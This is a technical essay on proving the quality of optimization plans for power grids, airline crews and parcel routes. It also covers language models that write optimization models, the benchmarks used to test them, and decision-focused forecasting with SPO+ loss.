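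Like the plan, the dual bound can fail on the real grid. It carries over only if the simplified model allows everything the real grid allows, which the DC model does not guarantee. In a network with loops, the DC model fixes how power divides between routes, and this can rule out a cheap plan that the AC equations would permit. A gap of 0.1 per cent in the DC problem therefore does not guarantee the same gap in the AC problem.

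### What convex relaxations can prove

Convex relaxations avoid this error because they only loosen the AC equations. For the line above, with V₁ = 1, W = V₂², c = V₂ cos δ and s = V₂ sin δ, the two power equations become P = s / x and Q = (c − W) / x, which are linear. The only nonconvex condition left is c² + s² = W. Replacing its equals sign with ≤ makes the set of solutions convex, and an optimizer can then find the true best value of the relaxed problem.

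For the £5,550 plan, where x = 0.3, the relaxation requires s = 0.45 and c = W, so W² + 0.2025 ≤ W. This inequality holds only for W between about 0.28 and 0.72, but a city voltage of at least 0.95 needs W to be at least 0.9025. This proves that the plan cannot meet the voltage limit at any angle.

A relaxation can therefore prove that an AC problem has no solution, or give a lower bound on its cost. It does not always give a usable plan, because its solution may satisfy the relaxed inequality but not the original equation. In a network with loops, the angles must also be consistent around each loop, which this relaxation does not enforce. If the solution satisfies the original equation and any loop conditions, it is proved optimal for the AC problem.

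Finding a good plan is a separate problem, which the US research agency ARPA-E posed in its Grid Optimization Competition. Challenge 3 combined unit commitment with AC power flow, line switching and protection against the failure of individual lines. The final event used networks of 73 to 23,643 buses, the points where lines and plants connect. Its three divisions were for plans covering the next few hours, the next day or two, and the next week or so.

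Most of the methods Holzer and colleagues describe solved the problem in two steps. A MIP solver chose the switches using simplified power flow, and a nonlinear solver then worked out an AC operating point. One team found that ignoring line losses in the first step often left too few generators on, which led to large penalties in the second.

| Entry | Total score, $ billion | Scenarios with the best result (of 667) |
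|---|---|---|
| Best result for each scenario, all entries | 1,124.4 | 667 |
| GOT-BSI-OPF | 1,120.3 | 47 |
| TIM-GO | 1,119.1 | 89 |
| YongOptimization | 1,103.1 | 331 |
| Organizers' benchmark | 1,091.4 | 0 |

The scores measure the value of the electricity supplied minus the cost of supplying it and any penalties. YongOptimization won the largest prize, but two other teams had higher total scores, probably because they did better on some very large problems. Two teams scored zero.

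The organizers checked the feasibility of every plan with their own program. But that program treated several important constraints, including the balance of supply and demand, as soft, meaning a plan could break them and take a penalty in its score. In the best plans for the shortest horizon, penalties for imbalance were usually well under 1 per cent of the score. Penalties for missing reserves were often between 1 and 10 per cent, and a real operator would find those shortfalls harder to accept.

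No one proved how close these plans were to optimal. Holzer and colleagues had no rigorous relaxation, so they compared the plans with a simplified market that has no network. This comparison does not give a guaranteed bound for these problems. For the shortest horizon, the difference was usually below 10 per cent of that market's total value and often below 1 per cent. As a share of generation cost, it was typically between 10 and 1,000 per cent. The value of supplying customers is so large that almost any difference in cost looks small compared with it.

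*Managing power balance and reserve feasibility in the AC unit commitment problem* (2024) reports finding plans for all its Challenge 3 cases within two hours, with line failures and line switching left out. It concludes that AC unit commitment at industrial scale is within reach. This is believable for finding good plans, but proving an optimality gap at that scale would still require a bound on the optimal value.

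### Balancing the grid in Great Britain

British generators largely set their own schedules and notify the National Energy System Operator (NESO). Its engineers then pay plants to raise or lower their output until the system balances. A project summary published by the Energy Networks Association called this process "highly manual" and said it was putting growing pressure on engineers. The project team wrote down the optimization problem that NESO would ideally solve and listed the simplifications NESO makes in practice. The team also catalogued every action in the control room, but the list was so complicated that they had to make it an interactive map.

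NESO has since automated much of this. In December 2023 it launched the Open Balancing Platform, which let engineers send instructions to many batteries and small plants at once, according to its *Balancing programme* page. The older software still calculated how much each zone should contribute, except for the battery zone. NESO explains in *Answers to your questions* that engineers estimated the battery zone's contribution by hand until an update planned for October 2024.

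A new National Dispatch Optimiser was live by March 2026, with the old software still running alongside it. NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026) describes automated advice every five minutes that covers the whole system and accounts for network constraints.

NESO's engineers, rather than the optimizer, plan which large plants to start and stop. In November 2025, NESO described feeding those decisions into the optimizer as "a manual process". In the three-plant problem, people would choose the switches, which make the problem hard, and software would choose the outputs. In May 2026, NESO's *Technology Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026) still showed scheduling on the old system, with full migration due by December 2027. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a planned change in which engineers will set the limits for congested parts of the network and the optimizer will choose among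 the plants there.

NESO recruited more dispatch engineers as it automated, and its plans for 2025 included one working on batteries around the clock. A further programme, Volta, aims to add machine-learned forecasts and optimizers that plan several steps ahead, according to a conference presentation published by ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators. NESO's *Volta Programme* roadmap runs into 2027 and includes a period in which the new tools will shadow the control room.

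NESO calls the optimizer's output advice and does not give an optimality gap for it. Its published measure of efficiency is the skip rate, which is how often engineers pass over a cheaper unit for a more expensive one. The skip rate is useful for finding waste, but it cannot replace a dual bound, because an optimal plan can include skips. The £5,550 plan is optimal, for example, even though it skips plant B for plant C when only running costs are counted. NESO also lists legitimate reasons for skips, such as technical limits and operational risk.

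The feasibility of grid operation came into question during a heatwave in June 2026, when NESO issued notices on 24 and 26 June asking for more capacity. *Energy minister accused of misleading MPs over grid safety limits* (Jones, 2026) reported that leaked NESO papers recorded five constraint breaches on 23 June. According to Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026), the energy minister told Parliament in December that reserves during the heatwave may have fallen below the required level, which revised earlier assurances to ministers. A reserve requirement is a single inequality that can be checked quickly if the figures for what each plant could have delivered are right, but more than five months later it was still uncertain whether the requirement had been met. The regulator, Ofgem, expects to publish its conclusions by 31 January 2027.

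### Airline crews and parcel routes

Airlines have better grounds for calling their plans proved. A crew works a pairing, a sequence of flights that starts and ends at the crew's home base and obeys the rules on rest and working hours. The airline needs a set of pairings that covers every flight once at the lowest cost. A large airline has too many possible pairings to list, so planners use column generation, which starts with a small selection and adds others as needed.

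The method sets a price for each flight, as the proof of the £5,500 bound did for power. It then searches for a legal pairing that costs less than the total price of its flights. If it finds one, it adds the pairing and recalculates the prices. If none exists, every plan, including those built from pairings the computer never listed, must cost at least the sum of all the flight prices.

For example, suppose there are three flights. A pairing can cover any one of them for £8,000 or any two for £10,000, but not all three. If each flight is priced at £5,000, no pairing costs less than the total price of its flights, so no plan can cost less than £15,000. The best actual plan uses one double and one single pairing and costs £18,000. Branching can close this £3,000 gap, as it closed the gap for the three plants.

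Stopping early still gives a valid bound, but a weaker one. If no remaining pairing costs over £100 less than the total price of its flights, and the plan uses at most 500 pairings, the bound drops by at most £50,000. This works only if the search for pairings is exhaustive. Airlines often use faster searches that can miss a pairing, in which case the prices don't guarantee a bound.

Even a valid optimality bound covers only one stage of planning. Airlines usually set the timetable first, then assign aircraft, then crews, so an optimal crew plan may be based on a poor timetable. Storms and breakdowns then force staff to revise the plan during the day. In December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights after a winter storm, when its crew-scheduling software could not keep up and staff had to match crews to flights by hand.

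Parcel companies mostly plan routes without a proven bound on how far those routes are from the best possible. UPS built ORION, a system that suggests a delivery order to each driver, and rolled it out to about 55,000 American routes. A driver can make 120 stops in about 10^198 different orders. ORION uses heuristics, methods that search for good routes without providing such a bound. A typical heuristic starts with a route, swaps a few stops and keeps the change if the route improves.

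UPS has estimated that its routing software, ORION, saves $300 million to $400 million a year. That figure compares ORION's routes with the ones drivers took before, so it does not measure how much shorter the routes could still be. Mathematicians can in principle put a bound on that gap, and they have proved that one tour through 85,900 points is the shortest possible. But a delivery route must also satisfy time windows and local rules, and the dispatcher needs it by morning. UPS has little reason to pay for a proof when a slightly longer route only uses some extra fuel.

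In the table, a proved gap is one that the solver reports. None of these tasks routinely gives planners a certificate that a separate program has checked.

| Task | Method | Feasibility proved? | Gap proved? | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US day-ahead commitment | MIP with DC power flow | In the DC model only | Yes, for the DC model | Cautious line limits, voltage rules, reruns |
| US real-time dispatch | Linear program every five minutes | In the linear model only | Yes, for the linear model | Extra starts and emergency orders |
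| AC unit commitment (research) | MIP, then a nonlinear solver | Checked separately, with some constraints soft | No | Not yet in routine use |
| British balancing | Optimizer advice every five minutes | No published proof | None given | Starting large plants, setting limits, final decisions |
| Airline crew pairing | Column generation with branching | For the rules in the model | Yes, if the search for pairings is exhaustive | Repairs after disruption |
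| Parcel routing (ORION) | Heuristics | Easy to check for the rules in the model | No | Drivers' departures from the suggested route |

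## AI that writes the optimization model

Every method in that table starts from a model that people wrote by turning plant data, network drawings, contracts and operating rules into variables and constraints. The work takes specialists. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the solver company Gurobi in which 82 per cent of respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate. Language models can now do much of this work, but a solver's certificate takes the finished model as given, so it offers no protection against mistakes made in writing the model.

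### From a description to a running program

Suppose an operator gives an AI the table of plants and a note asking for 150 MW for one hour at the lowest cost. A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. The AI extracts the quantities and labels the role of each one. The 150 is a requirement, the 80 is plant B's capacity and the £800 is a cost.
2. It proposes a formulation, meaning the variables, the constraints and the objective. It has to work out that the problem needs on/off switches, which the note does not mention.
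3. It writes the formulation as code for a solver.
4. It runs the code.
5. It reads the result or the error message, revises its work and runs the code again.

Two systems from 2024 set the pattern for AI that writes optimization models. OptiMUS, by AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, uses separate modules to formulate the model, write the code and debug it. Autoformulation, by Astorga and colleagues, searches a tree of partly finished formulations and develops the most promising ones.

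Newer designs are often simpler. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared adapted versions of both systems with a single AI that writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises. Every method used the same small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on nine benchmarks.

| Method | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 46.5% |
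| Autoformulation | 52.6% |
| OptiMUS | 60.7% |
| Single AI in a loop | 65.2% |
| Single AI in a loop, with a written formulation it can edit | 67.5% |

The simple loop also processed just over a third as much text as either older system. Revision helped less when the AI was stronger. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the loop raised the score from 66.5 to 72.5 per cent.

The repair step mostly fixes code. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), existing systems start debugging only when the code raises an error. A missing constraint doesn't raise an error, and missing constraints made up 37 per cent of the errors in the paper's count on one benchmark, NL4Opt.

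Extraction is hard even when all the numbers are in a short text. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, had a small AI label the role of every number in NL4Opt problems and then build models from the labels. They examined 155 models that gave the right answer but behaved inconsistently with the labels. In 77 per cent of these cases the labels were wrong, for example because the AI had marked a rate per unit as a requirement. Real inputs are messier, since the number an operator needs may be in a spreadsheet, a drawing or a contract clause, or may have to be worked out from past data. *NLData2Opt* (2026) is a benchmark for working out numbers from past data.

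### Benchmarks and their answer keys

NL4Opt, from a 2022 competition, was the first of these benchmarks. *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026) describes it as 1,101 word problems from six fields, including advertising and transport, with 289 set aside for testing. The problems are all linear programs, and most are small enough for a textbook. IndustryOR followed with 100 problems from industry. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists the best published scores on both benchmarks and on RetailOpt-190, whose problems have several interacting constraints.

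To create MIPLIB-NL, experts wrote plain-language descriptions of 223 existing real-world mixed-integer programs, some with around a million variables, according to *OptSkills* (2026). *Opt-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that AI models fine-tuned for optimization, some of which do well on the small problems, got between 0 and 5.5 per cent of these right.

| Benchmark | Problems | Best reported result |
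|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 short word problems | 97.3% correct |
| IndustryOR | 100 problems from industry | 57% correct |
| RetailOpt-190 | 190 retail problems with interacting constraints | 31.1% correct |
| MIPLIB-NL | 223 descriptions of real, often very large programs | 5.5% correct (fine-tuned models only) |
| OR-License | 31 tasks from paid consulting projects | 88.4% feasible |

Most of these tests solve the AI's program and compare only its optimal cost with a stored answer. Some also miss errors about which variables must be whole numbers. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) passes a model if its cost matches the stored answer when its variables are treated either as whole numbers or as fractional. A three-plant model that wrongly allows fractional on/off switches would therefore pass, because it gives the correct £5,550 with whole-number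 switches, even though its solution as written would start five-sixths of plant C.

The stored answers are often wrong too. Eleven experts checked the main benchmarks for *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) and found errors in more than 15 per cent of the problems in every benchmark but one, and in 54 per cent of those in IndustryOR. Some problems made no logical sense, some lacked the data needed to solve them, and others had the wrong answer. A separate review for *OptiMind* (2025) found errors in 50 per cent of IndustryOR problems. Even in NL4Opt, Li and Hai found that 18 of 207 stored answers disagreed with the benchmark's own annotated models. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) used GPT-4 to turn the annotated problems into code and treated the solved results as the correct answers, so its answer key came partly from an AI.

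*Large Language Models as Optimizers* treats published scores as optimistic upper bounds for this reason, but a wrong answer key can also lower a score by marking a correct optimization model wrong. A score of 57 per cent on a test with errors in half its problems is therefore weak evidence of how often the AI is right.

OR-License, from October 2026, uses a better evaluation method. Its 31 tasks come from consulting projects for which clients paid a total of $3.68 million, and the AI receives the client's original materials with identifying details removed. The AI can question a simulated client, which provides facts about the business but no optimization expertise. Hidden programs then check the AI's plan against the client's requirements and compare its cost or profit with that of the plan the client originally accepted. The AI gets credit for a task only if its plans are feasible in every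 test case.

Wang and colleagues ran eleven AI models five times on each task. Grok 4.6 produced feasible plans most often, in 88.4 per cent of runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5 per cent. The lowest rate was 45.2 per cent. When the plans were feasible, all eleven models came within about 3 per cent of the experts' results on average, and several did slightly better than the experts. Most of the remaining gap between AI and experts comes from infeasible plans. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score may already be out of date.

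The AI models' mistakes were mostly in understanding and formulating the problem. Errors in code or delivery were the largest category for only two of the eleven models. The models also asked most of their questions too early. Between 87 and 98 per cent came before they had written any solver code, although later questions, prompted by a draft plan, were often more likely to clear up a real problem.

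The test can measure all this because experts had already solved each problem and could write a program that checks the client's requirements. An operator with a new problem has no such program, and writing one requires the same reading of the contracts and rules as writing the model.

### A certified plan that falls 5 MW short

Suppose demand is 165 MW, and plant C's 60 MW limit appears in its grid connection agreement but not in the spreadsheet that the AI receives. The AI still needs a constraint that keeps C's output at zero when the plant is off. A common choice is c ≤ 1,000w, where 1,000 is large enough not to restrict C's output when the plant is on. The program runs without errors even though it omits the 60 MW limit.

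| Plants on | Lowest cost with the 60 MW limit | Lowest cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Infeasible | £6,225 |
| A and B | £6,400 | £6,400 |
| A, B and C | £6,700 | £6,700 |

The solver chooses A at 100 MW and C at 65 MW, and it can prove that this plan is optimal. The proof splits on C as before, with a bound of £6,225 if C is on and £6,400 if it is off. Every step is valid, so even a checker that has itself been proved correct will accept the certificate. When the operator runs the plan, C stops at 60 MW and the grid is 5 MW short.

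A better checker would not help, because it compares the certificate with the program, and the program does not contain the limit. Checking the program against the connection agreement would require a mathematical version of the agreement, which someone would also have to write. If the same AI writes that version from the same spreadsheet, it will omit the limit again.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) distinguishes models with too few constraints from models with too many. Extra constraints usually only waste money. For example, at a demand of 150 MW, a 40 MW limit on C would make the operator use A and B, a plan that works but costs £250 more than necessary. A missing constraint can produce a plan that fails. The paper traces nearly every wrong answer in its tests to the translation from words to model, because the solvers were sound.

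The missing limit often doesn't show in the results, either. At 150 MW, the best plan uses only 50 MW from C, so the faulty program returns the correct plan at the correct cost of £5,550. A benchmark would mark it right, and an operator could use it for weeks before demand rose far enough to expose the mistake. Li and Hai measured how common this is by deleting constraints from correct models, and found that the optimal cost did not change in 42 per cent of 846 cases.

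### Ways to catch a bad formulation

One remedy is back-translation, in which an AI describes the finished model in ordinary language and a person or another AI compares the description with the original request. An engineer would notice an error such as "Plant C can produce up to 1,000 MW". SAC-Opt, a 2026 system, compares the original requirements with ones it reconstructs from the code, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports that it improved accuracy by up to 21.9 per cent.

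An AI reviewer can also compare the request with the model directly. Li and Hai gave DeepSeek-V4-flash 132 altered models and 60 correct ones. It flagged 92 per cent of the altered models but also 20 per cent of the correct ones. Taking the majority of five opinions cut the false alarm rate to 12 per cent. In many of the false alarms, the reviewer confidently objected that variables should be whole numbers when the reference model did not require it. This kind of reviewer can help decide which models a person should look at first, but it cannot clear a model for use. It also cannot detect a limit that appears only in a document it was not given.

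Comparing independent formulations works better if the comparison covers more than the final cost. For the three plants at 150 MW, a correct model and the faulty one both give £5,550. But the faulty model allows A to produce 80 MW and C 70 MW, and the correct one forbids it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, use a logic solver to find such differences between the mathematics that an AI writes down and the code it produces. If there are none, the logic solver proves it. (*RPX* likewise proves things about two models that already exist, not about the words behind them.)

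In their test of 18,204 AI outputs, automatic repair raised the share in which the mathematics matched the code from 43 to 88 per cent. Only 40 per cent both matched and gave the right answer, so more than half of the matching pairs agreed on a wrong one. The test used small AI models and imperfect answer keys, but the gap is probably too large for errors in the keys to explain all of it. Repair also helped weak systems far more than strong ones. OptiMUS-0.3 went from 21 to 40 per cent correct, and OptiMind only from 62 to 63 per cent.

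Several drafts from one AI are not really independent. When Li and Hai had a small AI write eight models for each NL4Opt problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose only from 35 to 39 per cent. At least one of the eight models was right for 51 per cent of the problems, but the right answer was often not the most common one.

Li and Hai generated test cases that every correct model must pass. For example, raising a plant's capacity can never increase the lowest cost, and the program must have no solution when demand exceeds the plants' total capacity. The three plants can supply 240 MW, so an auditor could set demand to 250 MW. The faulty program would still find a plan, so the auditor would know that a limit was missing.

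These tests flagged none of 326 correct models. A rival method, which flags a model if a large change in a capacity barely changes its cost, flagged 55 per cent of them. It wrongly flags correct models because many real limits don't affect the best plan, just as C's limit doesn't at 150 MW.

But the tests can find an omission only with outside knowledge. When a correct formulation was available for comparison, they caught all 270 deleted constraints that met the conditions of Li and Hai's proof and 43 per cent of deleted constraints overall. They caught none without one. The 250 MW test, for example, works only if the auditor knows that the total should be 240 MW, because nothing in the faulty program indicates the missing 60 MW.

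A much easier check is to confirm that the program uses every number the AI extracted. Li and Hai's system rejects models that leave one out, and *OptiLoop* (2026) flags cost figures that appear in the data but not in the code. This would catch a limit that the AI read in the spreadsheet and then left out of the program, but not the limit in the connection agreement or a rule with no number in it, such as a ban on starting B and C together.

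That leaves expert audit, which can bring in knowledge from outside the documents. The evidence suggests that it is slow and still misses errors. For *OptiMind*, academics and doctoral students spent a month going over each of three benchmarks four times. They found five remaining problems in a version of IndustryOR that reviewers for *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) had already corrected. IndustryOR has 100 exercises, each about a page long, whereas a national grid model has thousands of plants and lines, and people keep changing them.

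### World models that AI drafts and people audit

ARIA's programme leaves this audit to people and tries to make it manageable. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple treats the world model as the "root of trust" for every later proof and requires teams of people to audit it, so the modelling language has to suit both people and proof software. AI would draft the model. It would extract figures from spreadsheets and drawings, propose corrections to inconsistent data, take models from scientific papers, update estimates from measurements, and discuss parts of the model with experts, much as programmers review each other's code.

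AI would also maintain the model. Dalrymple suggests, for example, using it to keep network models up to date as households install solar panels. If new panels supply 15 MW of a city's 165 MW demand but the operator's model does not include them, the operator starts A and B, the best plan for 165 MW, although A and C could meet the remaining 150 MW for £250 less. ARIA wants a version-control system for world models, like the ones programmers use for code, to record each change and check whether it conflicts with the rest of the model.

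By May 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards the audit. Ammann explains that frontier AI had progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training its own AI models to building tools. She writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The planned tools would help people state requirements that they know only tacitly or that are spread across several people. They would also show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions, and record where each choice came from. A tool that displayed each plant's maximum output in the model would immediately reveal C's 1,000 MW.

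A sceptic could say that this saves labour without adding a new kind of guarantee, since the AI is still only making proposals, as Dai and colleagues put it. The guaranteed-safe AI scale for world models supports this view, because level 3 depends on the experts' audit and not on who wrote the first draft. The certificate for the £5,550 plan proves the same thing whether an engineer or an AI wrote the program. If auditing a draft takes as long as writing one, the AI may not save much labour either.

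On the evidence so far, the sceptic is right about the kind of guarantee, because none of the remedies proves that a model matches what its users meant. The remedies that prove anything show only that two formal objects agree or that a model is wrong.

Saving labour could still make the guarantee more valuable. Human modellers also leave things out, often because including them takes too long, and the errors in the benchmarks show that experts' answers can be wrong. OR-License cannot show whether AI or human modellers are more reliable, because it treats clients' accepted plans as correct and does not record how many drafts the experts needed. If AI reduced the labour of modelling enough, an operator could add breakdowns to the three-plant model, commission a second formulation from a different team and update both every week. The proof would be of the same kind, but it would cover more of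 what can go wrong.

That depends on auditing becoming easier along with drafting. Version control may help, since an auditor who has approved a model once could focus on what has changed and what the change affects. For the new solar panels, that might be a single number. But the first audit still has to cover the whole model, including the limits that nobody wrote down.

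## Forecasts that feed an optimizer

A model that has passed its audit still needs new numbers every day. The three-plant program needs a demand figure, and new running costs when fuel prices change. Operators have to commit plants before they know these numbers, so they forecast them, often with a machine learning model that uses data such as the weather, the time of day and recent prices. A solver then finds the best plan for those forecasts. Researchers call this approach predict-then-optimize. *Global-Decision-Focused Neural ODEs for Proactive Grid Resilience Management* (2025) lists several uses on power grids, including scheduling around forecasts of wind and solar output and sending out repair crews ahead of predicted outages.

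In the simplest version, the program does not record how uncertain the forecast is. If the forecast puts demand at 150 MW, the solver returns the certified £5,550 plan with plants A and C. If demand turns out to be 165 MW, the certificate is still valid, but those two plants can supply only 160 MW. In guaranteed-safe AI, the forecast is part of the world model, and a learned forecast ranks no higher than level 2 on the framework's scale for world models unless experts fully audit it.

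A wrong price does less damage than a wrong demand figure. Prices appear only in the objective, so an error in them can make a plan too expensive but never infeasible. Most of the research is about this easier case.

### A small error that costs more than a large one

Suppose the operator knows everything about the three plants except C's running cost, p pounds per MWh. Running A and C costs £3,300 + 50p, and running A and B costs £5,800 whatever p is. Running A with C is therefore cheaper as long as p is below 50. This threshold is higher than B's running cost of £40 per MWh because B costs more to start.

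| Forecast of p | Actual p | Error | Plants chosen | Actual cost | Lowest possible cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £49 | £9 | A and C | £5,750 | £5,750 | £0 |
| £51 | £49.50 | £1.50 | A and B | £5,800 | £5,775 | £25 |

The first forecast is £9 out but on the right side of £50, so the operator still gets the best plan. The second would score better on accuracy because it is only £1.50 out, but it is on the wrong side of £50 and costs the operator £25.

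The last column shows the decision regret, which is the actual cost of the chosen plan minus the lowest cost available to someone who knew the true prices. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training forecasting models on this quantity, which they named the SPO loss after their title. Write q for the true costs, q̂ for the forecast costs, x*(q̂) for the plan the solver picks using the forecast, and z(q) for the lowest possible cost at the true prices. Then:

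> SPO loss = q·x*(q̂) − z(q)

If several plans tie at the forecast costs, the main definition scores the forecast by the worst of them. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by forecasting zero for every cost, since all plans would then tie.

They illustrate the idea with a choice between two roads, where the cost of each depends on one measured factor. They fit straight lines to 20 data points that follow curves. The lines with the smallest squared error stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so they lead to the wrong choice of road over a wide range of that factor. The lines with the smallest SPO loss fit the data very poorly but lead to the right choice for all 20 points.

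In the second row of the table, where the forecast is £51, the solver can prove that no plan costs less than £5,800, but A and C would actually have cost £5,775. This dual bound is valid at the forecast prices but is not a reliable lower limit on the real bill.

### A version of regret that training can use

To train most machine-learning models, a program repeatedly works out which small change to the model's parameters would reduce the loss, and makes that change. This does not work with the SPO loss. If C's true price is £49.50, every forecast between £20 and £50 has a regret of zero and every forecast above £50 has a regret of £25. Moving a forecast from £53 to £52 leaves the regret at £25, so the program finds no small change that reduces the loss, even though a forecast of £49 would reduce it to zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas also show that minimizing the number of errors in a yes-or-no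 classification, which can be NP-hard, is a special case of minimizing the SPO loss.

They therefore replace the regret with a surrogate, the SPO+ loss, which is never lower than the regret. It is also convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum of the loss itself that is worse than the global minimum. They derive the loss in three steps.

1. The chosen plan costs z(q̂) at forecast prices, so for any number α the regret equals (q − αq̂)·x*(q̂) + αz(q̂) − z(q). Replacing the chosen plan in the first term with whichever feasible plan makes that term largest can only raise the total.
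2. Set α = 2. The best α for each data point would lose nothing in the first step, but a fixed value keeps the training problem manageable.
3. The term z(q̂) is not convex. Replace it with q̂·x*(q), the forecast cost of the plan that is truly best. This cannot be lower than z(q̂), the lowest forecast cost of any plan.

The result is:

> SPO+ loss = max over feasible x of (q − 2q̂)·x + 2q̂·x*(q) − z(q)

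To find the slope, the training program runs the solver at the costs 2q̂ − q, which are the forecast costs with their errors doubled. The slope is 2(x*(q) − x*(2q̂ − q)), or twice the difference between the truly best plan and the plan for the doubled error. With a true price of £49.50, the two losses compare as follows:

| Forecast of p | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | £0 | £0 |
| £49.90 | £0 | £15 |
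| £51 | £25 | £125 |
| £53 | £25 | £325 |

At a forecast of £51, doubling the error gives £52.50, and the solver switches C off. The best plan under the true costs runs C at 50 MW, so the slope is 2 × 50, or £100 of loss for every £1 on the forecast. The slope now pushes the forecast down during training, and the loss reaches zero at £49.75. The drawback is that the surrogate penalizes a forecast of £49.90 for being close to the switching point, even though it leads to the right plan.

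A model with the lowest SPO+ loss need not have the lowest regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ loss also minimizes regret when the full distribution of the costs is known and is continuous and symmetric about its mean. Electricity prices often are not symmetric, because they can spike much further than they fall. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) derives bounds on how much excess regret a model can have for a given excess of SPO+ loss.

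### Getting a gradient out of a solver

SPO+ is one method of decision-focused learning, which trains a forecast on the decisions it leads to. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describe a difficulty common to these methods. The model's parameters determine the forecast, the forecast determines the plan, and the plan determines the cost. Training multiplies the rates of change along this chain. But for a linear program, the rate at which the plan changes with the forecast is zero almost everywhere, because the best plan stays at one corner of the feasible region until it jumps to another.

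Some methods train the forecasting model by differentiating through the solver. If the objective is strictly curved, the best plan changes gradually with the forecast, and the rate of change can be calculated from the conditions that define the optimum. A linear program's objective is not curved, so these methods add a small curved term. For a mixed-integer program (MIP), they usually also drop the whole-number requirement, so the plans used in training can include fractional decisions, such as starting five-sixths of a plant.

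Other methods work around it. One adds random noise to the forecast, solves the problem many times and averages the plans. With a forecast of £49 and noise with a standard deviation of £2, about 31 per cent of the draws land above £50, and C's average output is about 35 MW. With a forecast of £48, it is about 42 MW. The average moves smoothly as the forecast changes, even though each plan jumps. Other methods change the loss, as SPO+ does, or train the model to rank the truly best plan above a set of stored alternatives. These methods need only the solver's answers, so they work with any commercial solver.

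The drawback is computing time, since training may have to solve the planning problem for every past example on every pass through the data. On a scheduling problem that took at most a tenth of a second to solve, Mandi and colleagues found that SPO+ and similar methods took almost 100 times as long to train as an ordinary forecast. Training would take much longer for a real grid. A standard solver took at least 18 minutes on each of MISO's day-ahead problems, and at that speed one pass through 1,000 past days would take more than 12 days on a single machine.

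The ranking methods in the benchmark reduced this computation by reusing stored plans, calling the solver only 5 per cent of the time. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) reduces it for certain problems, such as assignment and shortest paths, by using the solver's dual values to guide training between solves. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) addresses the flat regions by mixing in the ordinary prediction error, which always has a slope.

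### Results on benchmarks, batteries and medicines

Mandi and colleagues compared ordinary training with ten decision-focused methods. Six of their seven problems allow a direct comparison.

| Problem | Decision-focused compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Shortest path on a small grid | Worse or level when a straight-line model fits the data, mostly better when it fits badly |
| Investment portfolio | SPO+ slightly better in most versions, four other methods worse |
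| Shortest path across a map image | All the methods tested better |
| Scheduling machines around energy prices | Several methods better, others worse |
| Choosing items under a weight limit | Five methods better in every version, others mixed |
| Matching academic papers | Regret above 80 per cent for every method |

No method did best on every problem, though SPO+ was the most consistent. The scheduling problem, which is closest to unit commitment, is a MIP that assigns 10 to 20 tasks to three machines, using half-hourly Irish electricity prices from 2011 to 2013. The two methods that dropped the whole-number requirement did badly on it, probably because the relaxed plans were too different from the whole-number ones.

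Most of the forecasting models in the benchmark were deliberately simple, which left room for decision-focused training to help. A better forecaster might have narrowed the gap. But Elmachtoub and Grigas found that a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, a much more flexible method, even when the true relationship was highly nonlinear.

Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, got the opposite result when they planned the charging of a battery that buys and sells in India's day-ahead electricity market. Over 1,158 days held out of training, a plain average of three statistical forecasts had lower regret than all five decision-focused variants. It earned about 47,000 rupees a year more per megawatt of battery than the best variant, or 0.7 per cent of the profit available with perfect foresight. On 53 later days, when most prices were at the legal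 cap, no variant beat the average either, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that cutting forecasts down to India's price cap can reduce profit, even though actual prices cannot exceed the cap. Suppose a battery without energy losses can buy at 5 and sell at 10, trading costs 4 in total, and the cap is 10. A forecast of 7 and 14 has a gap of 7, so the battery trades and earns 1. Cutting the 14 to 10 reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 2 but also shrinks the gap to 3, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

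Decision-focused forecasts are especially prone to this problem. A battery that ends the day with the charge it started with profits from differences between prices, so adding the same amount to every price hardly affects its best schedule. Training on decisions therefore does little to keep the overall price level accurate, and a forecast that drifts too high hits the cap. Mukherjee and Panda address this by taking the level from a separate model. They limit their conclusion to the variants they tested and cite another 2026 study that reports strong results for decision-focused learning in energy storage.

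The clearest evidence from a working supply chain comes from Sierra Leone, where the government distributes free medicines to pregnant women and young children every quarter. Officials estimated that about 42 per cent of requests from health facilities went unfilled, sometimes while other facilities had a surplus. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that forecasts demand at each facility, using a model trained with extra weight on facilities likely to run short. A linear program then divides the stock to minimize the expected shortage.

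In 2023 the government used the system in five of 16 districts, selected at random. Patients there received an estimated 19 per cent more of the allocated medicines than they would have without it, and the government then extended the system nationwide. It cost only $30 a month in server fees. Pharmacists could override the allocations but mostly followed them.

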